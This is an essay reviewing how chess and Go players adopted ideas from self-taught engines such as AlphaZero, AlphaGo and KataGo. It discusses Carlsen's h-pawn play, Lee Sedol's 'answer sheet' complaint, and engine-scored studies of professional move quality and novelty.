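A player could conclude from these examples that a wall is worth only what its owner can do with it, and that an opponent who knows how to reduce or attack it can let the owner have it. Walls can still be worth building. Baker and Fan also show a game in which AlphaGo let White have three corners and relied on its own influence across the whole board. A wall's value depends on the position, so a player can't learn to judge it by memorising a sequence.

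Many players adopted the new openings without trying to understand why they were better. One amateur in a LessWrong discussion writes that some older corner variations have almost disappeared at his level, because players "have been told they are now bad" and lack the skill to understand every nuance. The change may hardly matter at that level. KataGo's developer argues that a small opening advantage means a lot between top engines but is easily lost among the mistakes of a human game. On this view, professionals have gained more from having an engine correct their errors quickly and consistently than from any new opening.

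### "An answer sheet"

Lee Sedol retired in 2019. He told 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, that he had learned Go as an art, which has no right answers and shouldn't have any. He said that since AI arrived, players had in effect been studying from an answer sheet. He had hoped to advance the game and show others a direction, but saw no way to do that when his job had become understanding and following the programs. According to SMARTmania, a dispute with the Korean Go association also contributed to his retirement, so AI may not have been the whole reason. But his complaint has been consistent, and in The Blue Roof's account he says that Go is now "mostly about how closely you study AI".

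In many positions, as at move 37, several moves are about equally good, so "answer sheet" overstates what an engine provides. The way players use engines makes the game look more settled than it is. Kim Tae-hoon, a professor at Sogang University, explains in the Korean daily 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* that professionals organise their study around the "blue spot", the mark for the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. A player who always starts from the blue spot will see one answer even where the estimate for the second-best move is practically as high.

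Other players object more to the habits that engines encourage than to the moves. Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about thirty young hopefuls in Seoul, says in 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that engines give the answer so quickly and easily that children may lose the ability to think for themselves. He wants them to understand why a move appears, not memorise it. A contributor to *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, another LessWrong discussion, recalls that at his Go school, reviewing games with an engine replaced the conversations between players that had made the reviews worthwhile. The Korean association's official similarly says in 세계일보 that a long-established study group of professionals has declined now that its members can study alone.

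Shin Jin-seo, the strongest player of the present generation, is more positive. At an April 2026 event reported in 아시아투데이's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*, he said he used to have a fighting style, but tried to become more like the programs when he saw them play purely to win, which struck him as very creative. He thinks there is a limit, though, and that nobody should give up a personal style to resemble an engine. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin has since won a match against KataGo with a two-stone head start.

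Lee has also become more hopeful, at least in some settings. He now says that Shin is so far above him that he would need a handicap to play him, and he attributes this to the enormous progress of AI. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that Lee told an AI conference in September 2026 that a player who understands about three out of ten of an engine's moves can be among the top-ranked. He also said that after years of study, players understand much more than they did and have begun to play a human kind of Go again. The three in ten is obviously a figure of speech, but it implies that even the best players follow engines mostly without understanding them. In March, Lee had said that he could no longer bring himself to doubt an engine's move.

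The association's official says professionals now fight in the centre more often, and attributes much of this to AI. According to the official, players follow an engine's sequence from the opening for as long as they can, but it is too precise for a human to follow all the way. The fight in the centre often begins when they leave that sequence.

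## AlphaZero's influence on grandmaster chess

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so chess players could not use it to find the best move in a position and had only the games that DeepMind chose to publish. In the first ten, published in December 2017 while leading grandmasters were playing a tournament in London, AlphaZero beat Stockfish by sacrificing pawns and even pieces for long-term advantages.

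Peter Heine Nielsen, who led the analysts working for the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, compares AlphaZero's release to friendly aliens landing in London, looking round and leaving again (*When Magnus met AlphaZero*, 2019). Players searched the accompanying paper for clues, but the training formula didn't help them, and a chart of AlphaZero's favourite openings stopped after a few moves. The chart did show that AlphaZero had won 27 of 50 games as White in the main line of the Spanish, the opening Carlsen relied on at the time, where no human had come close to causing him problems. A year later DeepMind published another 200 games, still without much explanation of the ideas in them.

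### The ideas in *Game Changer*

In January 2019 the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's chess. It came out during the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands, where many of the world's best players were competing. DeepMind gave Sadler and Regan unpublished games and evaluations, ran test games on request and reviewed the chess (Sadler and Regan, 2019). The book is therefore well informed but not independent.

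The AlphaZero idea that grandmasters adopted most was advancing the rook's pawn. The rook's pawns are the two at the edges of the board, and the one on the h-file usually stands in front of the castled king. Attackers traditionally pushed it to exchange it and open the file for a rook. AlphaZero often pushed it further, to h6 (or h3 as Black), and left it there. A pawn on h6 controls g7, a square that Black's king may later need. If Black has a bishop on g7, the pawn drives it away, sometimes into the corner, where the bishop further restricts the king.

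Other chapters cover sacrificing material for time or space and restricting the opponent's pieces, including the king. AlphaZero readily gave up a pawn if that left the opposing pieces with fewer useful moves. Much of the rest of its play matched what people had taught for two centuries, and Sadler and Regan thought this made the unfamiliar parts easier to learn.

One of the ten games from 2017, which they call "Risky rooks", combines all three themes. AlphaZero, playing White, was two pawns down after 45 moves. Each side still had a queen and two rooks, with a bishop for White and a knight for Black. White's h-pawn had reached h6. Stockfish had just moved its queen to h8, in the corner beside its king. The engines Sadler used for analysis chose the same move after six hours or more, though the corner looks like an odd place for a queen.

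AlphaZero then gave up a rook for the knight, which left it four points behind by the usual piece values. It put its other rook on f6 and its queen on f4. Stockfish's king could not move, and its queen had only two moves. On g7 the h-pawn would capture it, and if it took the rook on f6, AlphaZero's queen would recapture. AlphaZero protected the rook by advancing its g-pawn to g5, which freed its queen to capture a pawn on the other side of the board. Stockfish eventually gave up its queen for the rook and lost.

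The way older engines scored positions helps explain their mistake. Stockfish 8 added up separate scores for material, mobility, king safety and hundreds of finer points. In a sample position that Sadler and Regan print, mobility contributes about 150 units to each side's total and material about 8,600. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's engineers, told them that older engines applied such factors with little regard to the position, so the weights had to be low. A high weight for mobility would have distorted the score in positions where mobility didn't matter. A neural network can learn when mobility matters. An older engine could therefore put its queen in the corner with little reduction in its score, unless its search reached the moves that exploited the mistake.

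AlphaZero's search may have contributed too. Stockfish scores a position by the best line it has found, while AlphaZero averages over the moves it has examined, giving more weight to those it has examined most. Early in a search from another game, AlphaZero's expected score was 0.657, although the scores after individual moves ranged from 0.508 to 0.871. Sadler and Regan suspect that averaging steers AlphaZero towards positions with many good continuations. Such positions would suit people learning from its games, who can't rely on finding the only good move.

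AlphaZero's choices also surprised Sadler. In a game called "Endgame class", AlphaZero, playing Black, had an advanced pawn on a3, which he considered one of its strongest assets. It let White's knight take the pawn and pushed its g-pawn to g3, shutting in White's king. The knight later settled on f6, deep in Black's half of the board, where players normally want a knight but where it could not stop Black's c-pawn.

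Nielsen points out that AlphaZero's reputation for attacking play comes largely from the first ten games, and that with Black against the Spanish it chose the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess. He could see no explanation for that choice except that the Berlin is a good opening.

### Carlsen in 2019

At a press conference in Stavanger in June 2019, Carlsen said, "In essence I have become a very different player in terms of style." He credited AlphaZero and Daniil Dubov, a young Russian grandmaster known for original opening ideas.

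Carlsen's game against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov at that tournament resembled the games in the book. He gave up a pawn on the queenside, advanced his h-pawn to h6 and drove Black's bishop into the corner. Nielsen thought Black was strategically lost, despite being a pawn ahead and facing no immediate threat, but Mamedyarov drew. Carlsen also pushed his h-pawn in a similar opening against Alexander Grischuk, and won.

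The idea was not yet widespread. Two months earlier, in Shamkir, Mamedyarov had a pawn on h4 against Carlsen and could have pushed it to h3, attacking a bishop that had no comfortable retreat. Instead, he prepared a traditional attack along the h-file, and the game was drawn. Nielsen thinks AlphaZero would probably have pushed the pawn, and notes that neither the live commentators nor the players afterwards mentioned the move. Stockfish rated the push poorly at first but, given more time, evaluated the position as exactly equal, as it did after several other moves. The push was therefore playable, but Stockfish's evaluation doesn't show that it was better than the move Mamedyarov chose.

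Carlsen also changed how he protected his king. Castling moves the king towards one side of the board, usually behind a row of pawns. Sadler and Regan's statistics suggest that AlphaZero gave more weight than older engines to how many squares its king could move to. In Zagreb, Carlsen castled on the queen's side against Levon Aronian in a position where White had always castled on the king's side. His king looked exposed, but it had four squares available to Aronian's two, and his h-pawn was free to attack. He repeated the idea later that year against Fabiano Caruana. Nielsen does not call the move better than normal castling. The game against Aronian ended in a draw, and Nielsen thinks Carlsen missed his best chance after castling, which was to push the h-pawn to h6.

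In other games Carlsen used AlphaZero's actual moves. In a tie-break game against Wesley So, he played the same pawn sacrifice on move 10 that AlphaZero had played in a test game. DeepMind had started that test game from a set position after Black's ninth move, so AlphaZero had not chosen the opening. The sacrifice was the best move it could find in a position it rated poorly. Against Maxim Matlakov, Carlsen borrowed an early h-pawn push from one of AlphaZero's games with Stockfish.

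The game against So shows only that Carlsen had studied the book or the game. The queenside castling is more interesting because he applied a general idea to positions where, as far as anyone knows, there was no AlphaZero move to copy. But Nielsen made the connection between these games and AlphaZero, and he was describing his own team's successes. Carlsen's own statement is better evidence of where his ideas came from, though players don't always know what changed their style.

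### The study of "AlphaZero Ideas"

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tried to establish AlphaZero's influence statistically in *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022). They treat its arrival as an outside shock that chess players did nothing to cause, so a change in their play right afterwards may be its effect. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduces the paper's abstract and comments on it in a Marginal Revolution post, also titled *AlphaZero Ideas*.

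One study claims to provide the first causal evidence that an AI without human teachers produced ideas that improved human understanding. Its stated result is much narrower: at least Carlsen, the player with the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero, and other players "may have also done the same". Later work has been less careful. For example, *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on making AlphaZero more creative, cites the study to support the statement that professional players changed their style.

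A change in one player's habits can have several explanations. Suppose Carlsen pushed his rook's pawn twice as often after 2017 as before. He might have faced more opponents who put a bishop on g7, the setup against which the push works best. He might have got the idea from Dubov, or from an engine other than AlphaZero. A count of pawn pushes could show that he had adopted the idea, but not that he understood it.

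Strong players had pushed these pawns before. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for it decades earlier. Sadler and Regan include a 2007 game in which the young Carlsen pushed his h-pawn to h5 against Vasily Ivanchuk, used the threat of h6 to make Black weaken his king's position, and won on the other side of the board. Sadler and Regan liken AlphaZero's whole style to Garry Kasparov's, according to *Game changer*, Keene's (2019) review of their book.

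These precedents are a good reason not to call the idea new, but they don't explain well why play changed in 2019, because Larsen's games had been available all along. *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* (Doknjas, 2022) gives a more plausible explanation. Doknjas writes that the h-pawn advance was "not at all new", but that the new engines valued it much more highly than the old ones. A player who checked the push with an older engine would often have been discouraged from playing it. On this account, AlphaZero's effect on the use of the rook's pawn was roughly similar to TD-Gammon's effect on the use of the split in backgammon.

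The influence of the other new engines is harder to separate from AlphaZero's. Neural Stockfish can't have influenced Carlsen in 2019, since its first version came out in September 2020, but Leela Chess Zero could have. It appeared in 2018 and was free for anyone to run, so players could use it to analyse their own positions. Doknjas dates the sharp rise of h-pawn plans against the Grünfeld Defence, an opening in which Black puts a bishop on g7, to 2019 and the years after, and links it to neural engines in general. The dates alone don't show how much of the influence came from Leela and how much from AlphaZero. Carlsen's testimony and the moves he borrowed point to AlphaZero in his case, but Leela may well have mattered more for most grandmasters. Both programs taught themselves, so this uncertainty weakens the claim about AlphaZero much more than the claim that people learned from self-play.

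### How much difference it made

Cowen accepts that AlphaZero contributed ideas: the h-pawn push, the value of that pawn once it reaches h6, an occasional queen move into the corner at a1, and renewed respect for early twentieth-century openings such as the Queen's Gambit. But he thinks these ideas improved play very little. In his view, finding more talented players through the internet helped far more, and ordinary endgame study and copying Carlsen's physical training also helped more. He doubts that AlphaZero explains much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019, and points out that Carlsen has lost games since.

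Cowen gives an estimate without data. The later losses do little to support it, because an idea stops being an advantage once opponents have it too. But a player can adopt an idea without becoming much stronger, so Cowen and the economists he criticises could both be right. Deciding how much the ideas helped requires measuring how well people play.

Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that their decisions improved fairly steadily over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly when powerful home computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s, and the recent neural engines had no significant impact. This supports Cowen, at least for elite players. The steady rise could still hide some effect if players needed new sources of improvement to maintain the same pace.

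In a larger study, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) looked at tournament players in general and found a change, though it came later than AlphaZero. Elo ratings depend only on differences between players, so they stay the same if everyone improves equally. The study therefore used draws, which are more common between stronger players, in 3.9 million classical games from 2015 to 2023 between players rated at least 1500. About 24% of games were drawn up to early 2020, and about 28% from September 2021 onwards. The increase was also about four percentage points in games between the same two opponents with the same colours, so it didn't come from a change in who was playing whom.

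They then asked which earlier rating would have produced the later results, and fitted a straight line:

$$f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R$$

For a player rated 2000, the fitted line gives 2144, meaning that such players were drawing, winning and losing as players rated 2144 had before the pandemic. The gain is 206 points at 1700 and 82 at 2300. If the line continued to higher ratings, the gain would disappear at about 2700, roughly where the world elite begins. The fit stops at 2300, so this is only suggestive, but it would reconcile the general improvement with Bilalić's result for top players.

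Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that the cause was the first neural Stockfish, which ran on an ordinary laptop and was about 130 points stronger than the previous version. They say that players had sometimes doubted engines in slow, strategic positions, but now assume the recommended move is correct and try to understand it. Their data contain results but no moves, so they can't check this. The release also fell in the middle of the pandemic, when tournaments nearly stopped for eighteen months and many people practised online. A player who improved during that time would have returned with an outdated rating, producing much the same pattern without any help from Stockfish.

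The years before the pandemic are more informative about AlphaZero's influence, because its games, Leela and *Game Changer* had all appeared by January 2019. The draw rate hardly changed before March 2020, so if ordinary tournament players learned something from them, it didn't show in their results. A change confined to a few dozen grandmasters would be too small to detect among millions of games, and a more aggressive style might even reduce draws.

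### After the fashion

At the start of 2022, Doknjas still called the h-pawn advance perhaps the most popularised idea of the neural engines. Finding out whether grandmasters push the pawn as often today would require a year-by-year count of their moves, which neither Bilalić's measure of decision quality nor a table of results provides. The idea has probably become ordinary, since any grandmaster's engine now recommends the push where it works and opponents expect it.

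More recently, young elite players have deliberately chosen moves that engines rate slightly lower if opponents are less likely to have prepared for them, TechSpot reports. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, the 18-year-old Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered the Spanish Opening with a move that engines had long rated as flawed. Peter Leko, a former title challenger who was commentating, said he hadn't seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself, and lost. Players who do this still rely on engines, since they need to know how much weaker the move is and which move their opponents will have studied.

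## How much better professional Go players became

Professional Go players clearly improved once neural engines arrived, unlike the chess elite, a contrast Bilalić draws. The best evidence comes from two large studies that used an engine to score professional games from before and after 2016 on the same scale.

### Marking a move

In the longer of the two studies, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, had KataGo mark more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo looked at each position and chose a move of its own. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the professional had actually played. This took 10,000 simulated continuations per position, or 58 billion in all. The mark, which they call the Decision Quality Index,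 is

$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{engine}} - W_{\text{player}})$$

where both *W*s are chances of winning in per cent.

Suppose it is White's turn early in a close game. KataGo's move would give White a 48% chance of winning, but White plays a different move that gives 45.5%. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, so White's move scores 97.5. KataGo's move would have scored 100.

The index measures winning chances, not territory. In the opening, when both sides are near 50%, even a small mistake lowers the score. A player who is already 99% certain to win can give away ten points of territory and still score almost 100. The index is therefore best suited to the opening. Shin and colleagues used only the first 60 moves of each game because an earlier study had found little learning in later moves. A professional game lasts a little over 200 moves, so their results cover slightly more than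 the first quarter.

### The trend since 1950

Shin and colleagues took each player's median mark for each year, then fitted a model with one constant for each player and one for each year. The player constants account for lasting differences in strength, so the year constants show how the same people's play changed. The year constants hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose steeply. In a second model, which compared the same player at the same move number, an ordinary move reduced the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points less after the programs arrived than before.

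The long flat stretch surprised Shin and colleagues, who had expected gradual progress. Professionals in 2015 may still have played better openings than those in 1950. If each generation started out stronger than the last and then stayed at its own level, the player constants would absorb all the progress, leaving the trend flat. The rise after 2016 is easier to interpret, because it means that players who had stayed at much the same level for years began to play better.

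The one small exception to the flat trend was in the first ten moves, where quality seems to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then declined again. Shin and colleagues wonder whether players had found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't tell how good the openings were. This is a guess, but the split in backgammon had a similar history.

### New moves

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves so far different from every earlier game in their database. They subtracted its number from 60:

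$$\text{Novelty Index} = 60 - m$$

If the first nine moves had occurred before in the same order and the tenth had not, *m* is 10 and the index is 50. A higher index means that the first novel move came earlier. In more than half of games it came before move 10, and by move 21 the sequence was new in 99% of games.

The index fell slowly for decades, as expected, because a growing database contains more sequences that a new game might repeat. After the programs arrived, it rose sharply. Players were departing from previously recorded sequences earlier in the game, even though there were more of those sequences than ever. This doesn't mean that players were inventing moves, because copying an engine's new opening also raises the index. The variety of play could shrink at the same time.

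Novel moves also got better. Before the programs arrived, a novel move was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards that gap shrank by 0.52 points, to about 0.09. Novel moves still weren't better than other moves, so the data don't support the idea that playing something new is good in itself.

Novel moves account directly for only about 3% of the total improvement. Shin and colleagues define novelty so that each game has only one novel move, which makes novel moves about one in 60 of those they studied. These moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by about 0.6. Novelty may have contributed indirectly, by leading to positions in which players then chose better moves, but Shin and colleagues list the causal link as an open question. The paper's title suggests that novelty caused much of the improvement, which is more than the figures show.

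### Before and after February 2017

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) looked at a shorter period in more detail. The same team tracked corner sequences in *The dual edges of AI*. They divided the period at February 2017, when an update gave the public program Leela a neural network like AlphaGo's and, by their account, made it stronger than the best professionals.

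They had the later program Leela Zero mark the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, which comes to 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. The computation took about three months. Each player makes 15 of the 30 moves, and the score is the average difference from the engine's choice:

$$\text{Move Quality} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{n=1}^{15}\left(W_{\text{player},n} - W_{\text{engine},n}\right)$$

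A player who always chose the engine's move would score 0, and an average of −2 means losing two percentage points per move. The table below gives the results as losses. The earlier figures for errors and for the largest drop are calculated from the percentages that Choi and colleagues report.

| First 30 moves, per player and game | Before the release | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per move | 2.47 percentage points | −0.756 (30.5%) |
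| Errors: drops of 10 percentage points or more since the player's previous move | about 0.16 | −0.055 (33.7%) |
| Largest single drop | about 6.5 percentage points | −1.43 (21.9%) |

Professionals had been making a serious opening error about once in six games, and this fell to about once in nine.

The gain built up gradually. Before the release, move quality improved by 0.007 percentage points per quarter, and afterwards by about 0.12. In the first full quarter, players were about 0.15 points ahead of the old trend. By the end of 2019, the gain was about 1.3 points on the fitted line, more than half of the original gap. A gradual rise makes sense if players needed time to study. Because of it, the average gain of 0.756 points understates how much they had improved by the end.

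Players also chose the engine's first choice, and moves among its top three and top five, more often. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, likewise describe a steep increase from 2017 in agreement between human moves and those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program. Choi and colleagues take the closer match as confirmation that players were learning from engines, since rules forbid any help during a game. The match is good evidence that the moves came from engines, but players could produce it as easily by imitating the moves as by understanding them.

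### Where in the game they improved

Choi and colleagues also analysed longer stretches of the same games. Over the first 30 moves, players under 27, the median age, improved by an average of 0.203 percentage points per move more than older players. Over the first 180 moves, the difference was only 0.050. Multiplying each average by its number of moves gives totals of about 6 and 9 points, so the first 30 moves produced about two-thirds of the younger players' extra gain. Each of the next 150 added an average of about 0.02 points.

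*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study by some of the other team, found the same pattern for players as a whole. It used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Over that period, losses per move fell clearly in the first 50 moves of a game but did not visibly change between moves 51 and 140.

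Choi and colleagues suggest that players learned most in the opening because uncertainty is greatest there and moves become easier to judge as the board fills up. This doesn't fit well with the Korean data, in which players lost most per move in the middle of the game, so they had more to learn there but still didn't improve. A simpler explanation is that middlegame positions don't recur the way openings do, so a lesson from one has to be general enough to apply to another. Such lessons are much harder to get from an engine's list of moves.

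### Who gained most

Younger players gained 0.203 percentage points more than older players, or about 8% of the original gap, after controlling for the identities of both players and the quarter. When Choi and colleagues divided the players into three age groups instead of two, the youngest third gained 0.338 points more than the oldest third, and the middle third gained 0.248 more. The share of moves matching the engine's first choice also rose about three percentage points more for younger players than for older ones, which is roughly one extra matching move every two games. The improvement was largest in games between two young players and smallest in games between two older ones.

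Weaker professionals gained slightly more than stronger ones. The top tenth reduced their losses by up to 44.8%, and the bottom two-tenths by up to 49.3%. Some of the difference may be due to chance. If Choi and colleagues sorted players by their marks before the release, the bottom group would include people who had had a bad spell and would have recovered anyway. The large gain at the top is more interesting, because early chess computers had helped only players weaker than the computers themselves, and everyone is weaker than a superhuman program.

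### Were the engines the cause?

Because the new engines were available to everyone, there is no comparison group of professionals who lacked access to them. Leela's update came a few weeks after AlphaGo Master's online games, and AlphaGo's self-play games and the Leela Zero engine came out later in 2017. Comparing play before and after the February update therefore can't separate its effect from that of the other events.

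Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean control group, so they compare younger players with older ones, assuming that younger players took up engines more readily. Since older players used engines too, they argue, the difference between the groups understates the effect. They also checked whether the groups had been diverging before the release, and found quarterly differences close to zero. Young players normally improve with experience and older ones eventually decline, which could explain some of the later difference, but two years of parallel scores make it unlikely to explain all of it.

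A comparison between countries gave a similar result. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where no AlphaGo match had taken place and Google searches for AlphaGo were far less common. An expert told Choi and colleagues that Japanese players took up engines more slowly partly because they regard Go as an art. But public search interest is a poor measure of what professionals do in private, and the countries also differ in how their professionals train.

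Choi and colleagues tested whether any Go program would have helped professionals by giving them more practice. They looked at the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which was far weaker than the best professionals, and found that move quality did not rise afterward. This suggests that having a program to play against wasn't enough, though their main data begin in the same year, so they had few earlier games to compare with.

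Professional players serving in the South Korean army are the closest thing to a control group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and professionals in the army can enter at most one tournament a month. They have little time for study and no powerful computer. In a 2020 study, Shin and colleagues compared players who weren't serving when open engines became available with conscripts who went without them for at least six months. After the engines appeared, the players with access reduced their losses by 0.278 percentage points per move more than the conscripts, whose play showed no significant change. Between AlphaGo's victory and October 2017, when players could see AlphaGo's games but Leela Zero had not yet appeared, the difference between the groups was small and could easily have been chance.

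Conscripts lose practice partners and most of their tournaments as well as access to an engine. Shin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found that service alone made no significant difference. That estimate was fairly imprecise, with a standard error about a third the size of the effect it was meant to rule out. Still, the conscript comparison is the best evidence that engines caused the improvement, because it compares professionals from one country over the same months.

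Changes in online play are a less likely cause. Professionals were already playing on the internet before 2016, and nothing about it changed suddenly enough to explain the break. The pandemic moved tournaments online, but Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019 and the Korean data in March 2020. That move matters more for the long series, which runs to 2021 and may include moves chosen by an engine. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used a program during an online tournament match and later confessed. In that match, she lost an average of 1.02 percentage points per move over the first 50 moves, compared with 2.35 in her other games.

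Training did change, but mostly because of engines. When a player replaces group study with engine review, any improvement may come from the engine's better moves, quicker feedback, or more hours of study. None of the studies has records of how much each player used an engine, so they can't separate these effects.

Some aspects of professional play had also begun to change before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured tension, which is how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games it was stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise in about 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. They point out that programs with tree search had appeared shortly before the rise began, but those programs were far too weak to teach professionals much. Tension measures style, so this earlier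 change doesn't contradict the flat trend in quality, but it does make it risky to credit engines with every difference in modern Go.

Engines were very probably the main cause of the improvement, though how much of it they caused is less certain. The improvement followed decades of little change, was larger among players who probably used engines more, and was absent among players who had no access to them.

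### An engine as the judge

All these studies use an engine to decide which moves are good, so a player who copies the engine automatically scores higher. If KataGo preferred one corner sequence for no good reason and every professional started to play it, their Decision Quality Index would rise even though they played no better. The problem is worst for Choi and colleagues, because they judged moves with Leela Zero, the same program the Korean national team trained with.

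An engine that beats every professional is a good judge of most moves, but its estimates assume that both sides will keep playing about as well as it does. A move that sets a human opponent a very difficult problem can get a lower score because an engine would solve it. Cerioli and colleagues also warn that using KataGo as the reference may favour other programs of the same design, and that certain arrangements of stones can cause systematic errors in its estimates.

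Shin and colleagues tested whether copying could explain their result by removing every move that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves, about 60% of the total, showed a similar improvement after 2016. This test is useful but doesn't fully rule out copying, because memorising the engine's moves can also change the average quality of the moves that don't match. Suppose a player makes ten moves. Four match the engine, three lose one percentage point each, and three lose five each. The six that don't match lose three points on average. If she memorises the engine's answers for the three worst cases, those moves drop out of the sample and the average loss falls to one point, even though she plays the other three exactly as before.

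The two main studies evaluated play with different networks, KataGo and Leela Zero. These learned from separate self-play games, so a bias peculiar to one network is unlikely to explain both results. The networks could still share a bias that comes from their common method.

Game results offer a check that doesn't depend on an engine. In the Korean data, winners lost 3.43 percentage points per move over the first 150 moves and losers lost 3.88, so the engine's marks are related to who wins. Younger players, who improved most by the engine's standard, won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for rank and other factors, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points and attribute about a fifth of it to better opening moves. Game results, like ratings, can't show that everyone has improved, but these make it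 hard to believe that players were only learning to score better with the engine.

### What the gain is worth

The gain of 0.756 percentage points per move applies to 15 moves, so it adds up to about 11 percentage points by move 30. The engine's estimates imply that a player with the new opening skills would have a 61% chance of winning against an otherwise equal opponent with the old ones, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 80 points. The total gain is probably worth less than one point of territory, because Cerioli and colleagues find that engines turn an opening lead of 1.5 to 2 points into a decisive advantage.

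The gain matters much less in games between humans. Choi and colleagues found that a player whose opening moves were one percentage point better on average was only 2.6 percentage points more likely to win. On that basis, an improvement of 0.756 percentage points raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%, equivalent to 14 rating points. This estimate may be too low, since both players score well when they follow the same well-studied sequence and neither gains an advantage from it. Still, it supports the view of KataGo's developer that small opening advantages matter little between humans. A professional still playing 2015 openings in 2019 would have been at a modest disadvantage.

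### How far ahead the engines remain

By the end of 2019, professionals were still losing roughly 1.2 percentage points per move in the first 30 moves. Some of this may not be human error, since even the girl caught using an engine lost 1.02 points per move. Programs disagree with one another, and she may not have followed hers on every move. Professionals may therefore have little left to learn about the opening that this kind of marking can detect.

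The rest of the game is different. Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo to check 200 professional games from after 2016 and 200 games from computer tournaments, counting a move as an error if it lost at least three points of territory. Until either side's chance of winning rose above 90%, professionals erred on 4.4% of their moves and programs on 2.1%. Over whole games, professionals erred on 5% and programs on 21%, because programs give away points when they are sure to win and play on in hopeless positions where a professional would resign.

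The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. They erred on about 5 to 10% of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on almost 15% near move 180, possibly because of fatigue and short time limits as well as difficult positions. The programs' error rate stayed low throughout. Those tournaments also included programs no stronger than human amateurs, so the best engines presumably have an error rate below 2.1%.

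Ratings suggest a much wider gap. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human has exceeded a rating of 3,900, almost 1,300 points below AlphaGo Zero. Taken literally, this means a human would win fewer than one game in a thousand, though the programs' ratings probably exaggerate the gap. Shin Jin-seo won a match against KataGo when given a two-stone head start, a result that is easier for a player to interpret.

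## Whether Go players understood the programs or copied them

A professional who memorises an engine's corner sequence scores well for playing it whether or not she knows why it works. Her replies after the opponent deviates from it are better evidence of her understanding.

### Replies to unexpected moves

In their 2023 study of games since 1950, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that differed from KataGo's choice and graded the other player's reply. These replies also improved after the programs arrived, and the researchers conclude that players had not simply memorised sequences.

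The test is weaker than it sounds, because the first departure usually comes very early. Only about 40% of professional moves match KataGo's choice, so few games follow the engine for long. In Shin and colleagues' example, the opponent departs at move 3 by taking an empty corner, and the reply they examine is move 4. Every professional has met that position many times and could have looked up the answer at home. Departures at move 30 from a line that was popular at the time would be a much better test.

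They also found that moves 21 to 50 improved. They argue that players couldn't have memorised the best moves at that stage, since almost every game is unique by move 21. But a unique game can contain familiar parts. A player may reach move 25 with one corner still open and play an engine's sequence there from memory. She does have to judge whether the sequence suits the stones in the other three corners, so choosing well among memorised sequences takes some understanding.

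The South Korean data are harder to explain by memory alone. The improvement covered each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game. By then most corners are settled and the players are fighting over positions that neither has seen before.

Choi and colleagues found that move quality rose most in games between two young players. They take this as a sign of learning, because both players had probably studied with engines. Memorised sequences would produce the same result, however, since a sequence lasts only as long as both players follow it.

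The moves that young players gave up also hint at copying. Their rate of matching the engine's first choice rose 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, but their rate of matching any of its top five rose only 1.8 points more. Since the top five include the first choice, about two-fifths of the extra first-choice matches must, on balance, have replaced moves that the engine ranked second to fifth. Those moves are often nearly as good. A player who studies the engine's first choice would make that switch, while one who had only learned to judge positions better would have less reason to. This is only weak evidence, though, because the first choice is sometimes clearly best.

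### Seeing the moves or seeing the variations

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find out what kind of information players had learned from. They divided the South Korean data at AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and at the release of Leela Zero in October 2017.

Between those dates, players could study AlphaGo's games, but these showed only the moves. They argued about why it had chosen them and had to guess how it would have answered a different move. Leela Zero, used with a display program such as Lizzie, let players see the engine's analysis. Lizzie put coloured circles on the moves the engine was considering, each containing an estimated chance of winning. It also showed the continuation the engine expected and plotted the chance of winning over the whole game. A player who disagreed with the engine could enter her own move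 and see how the engine would respond.

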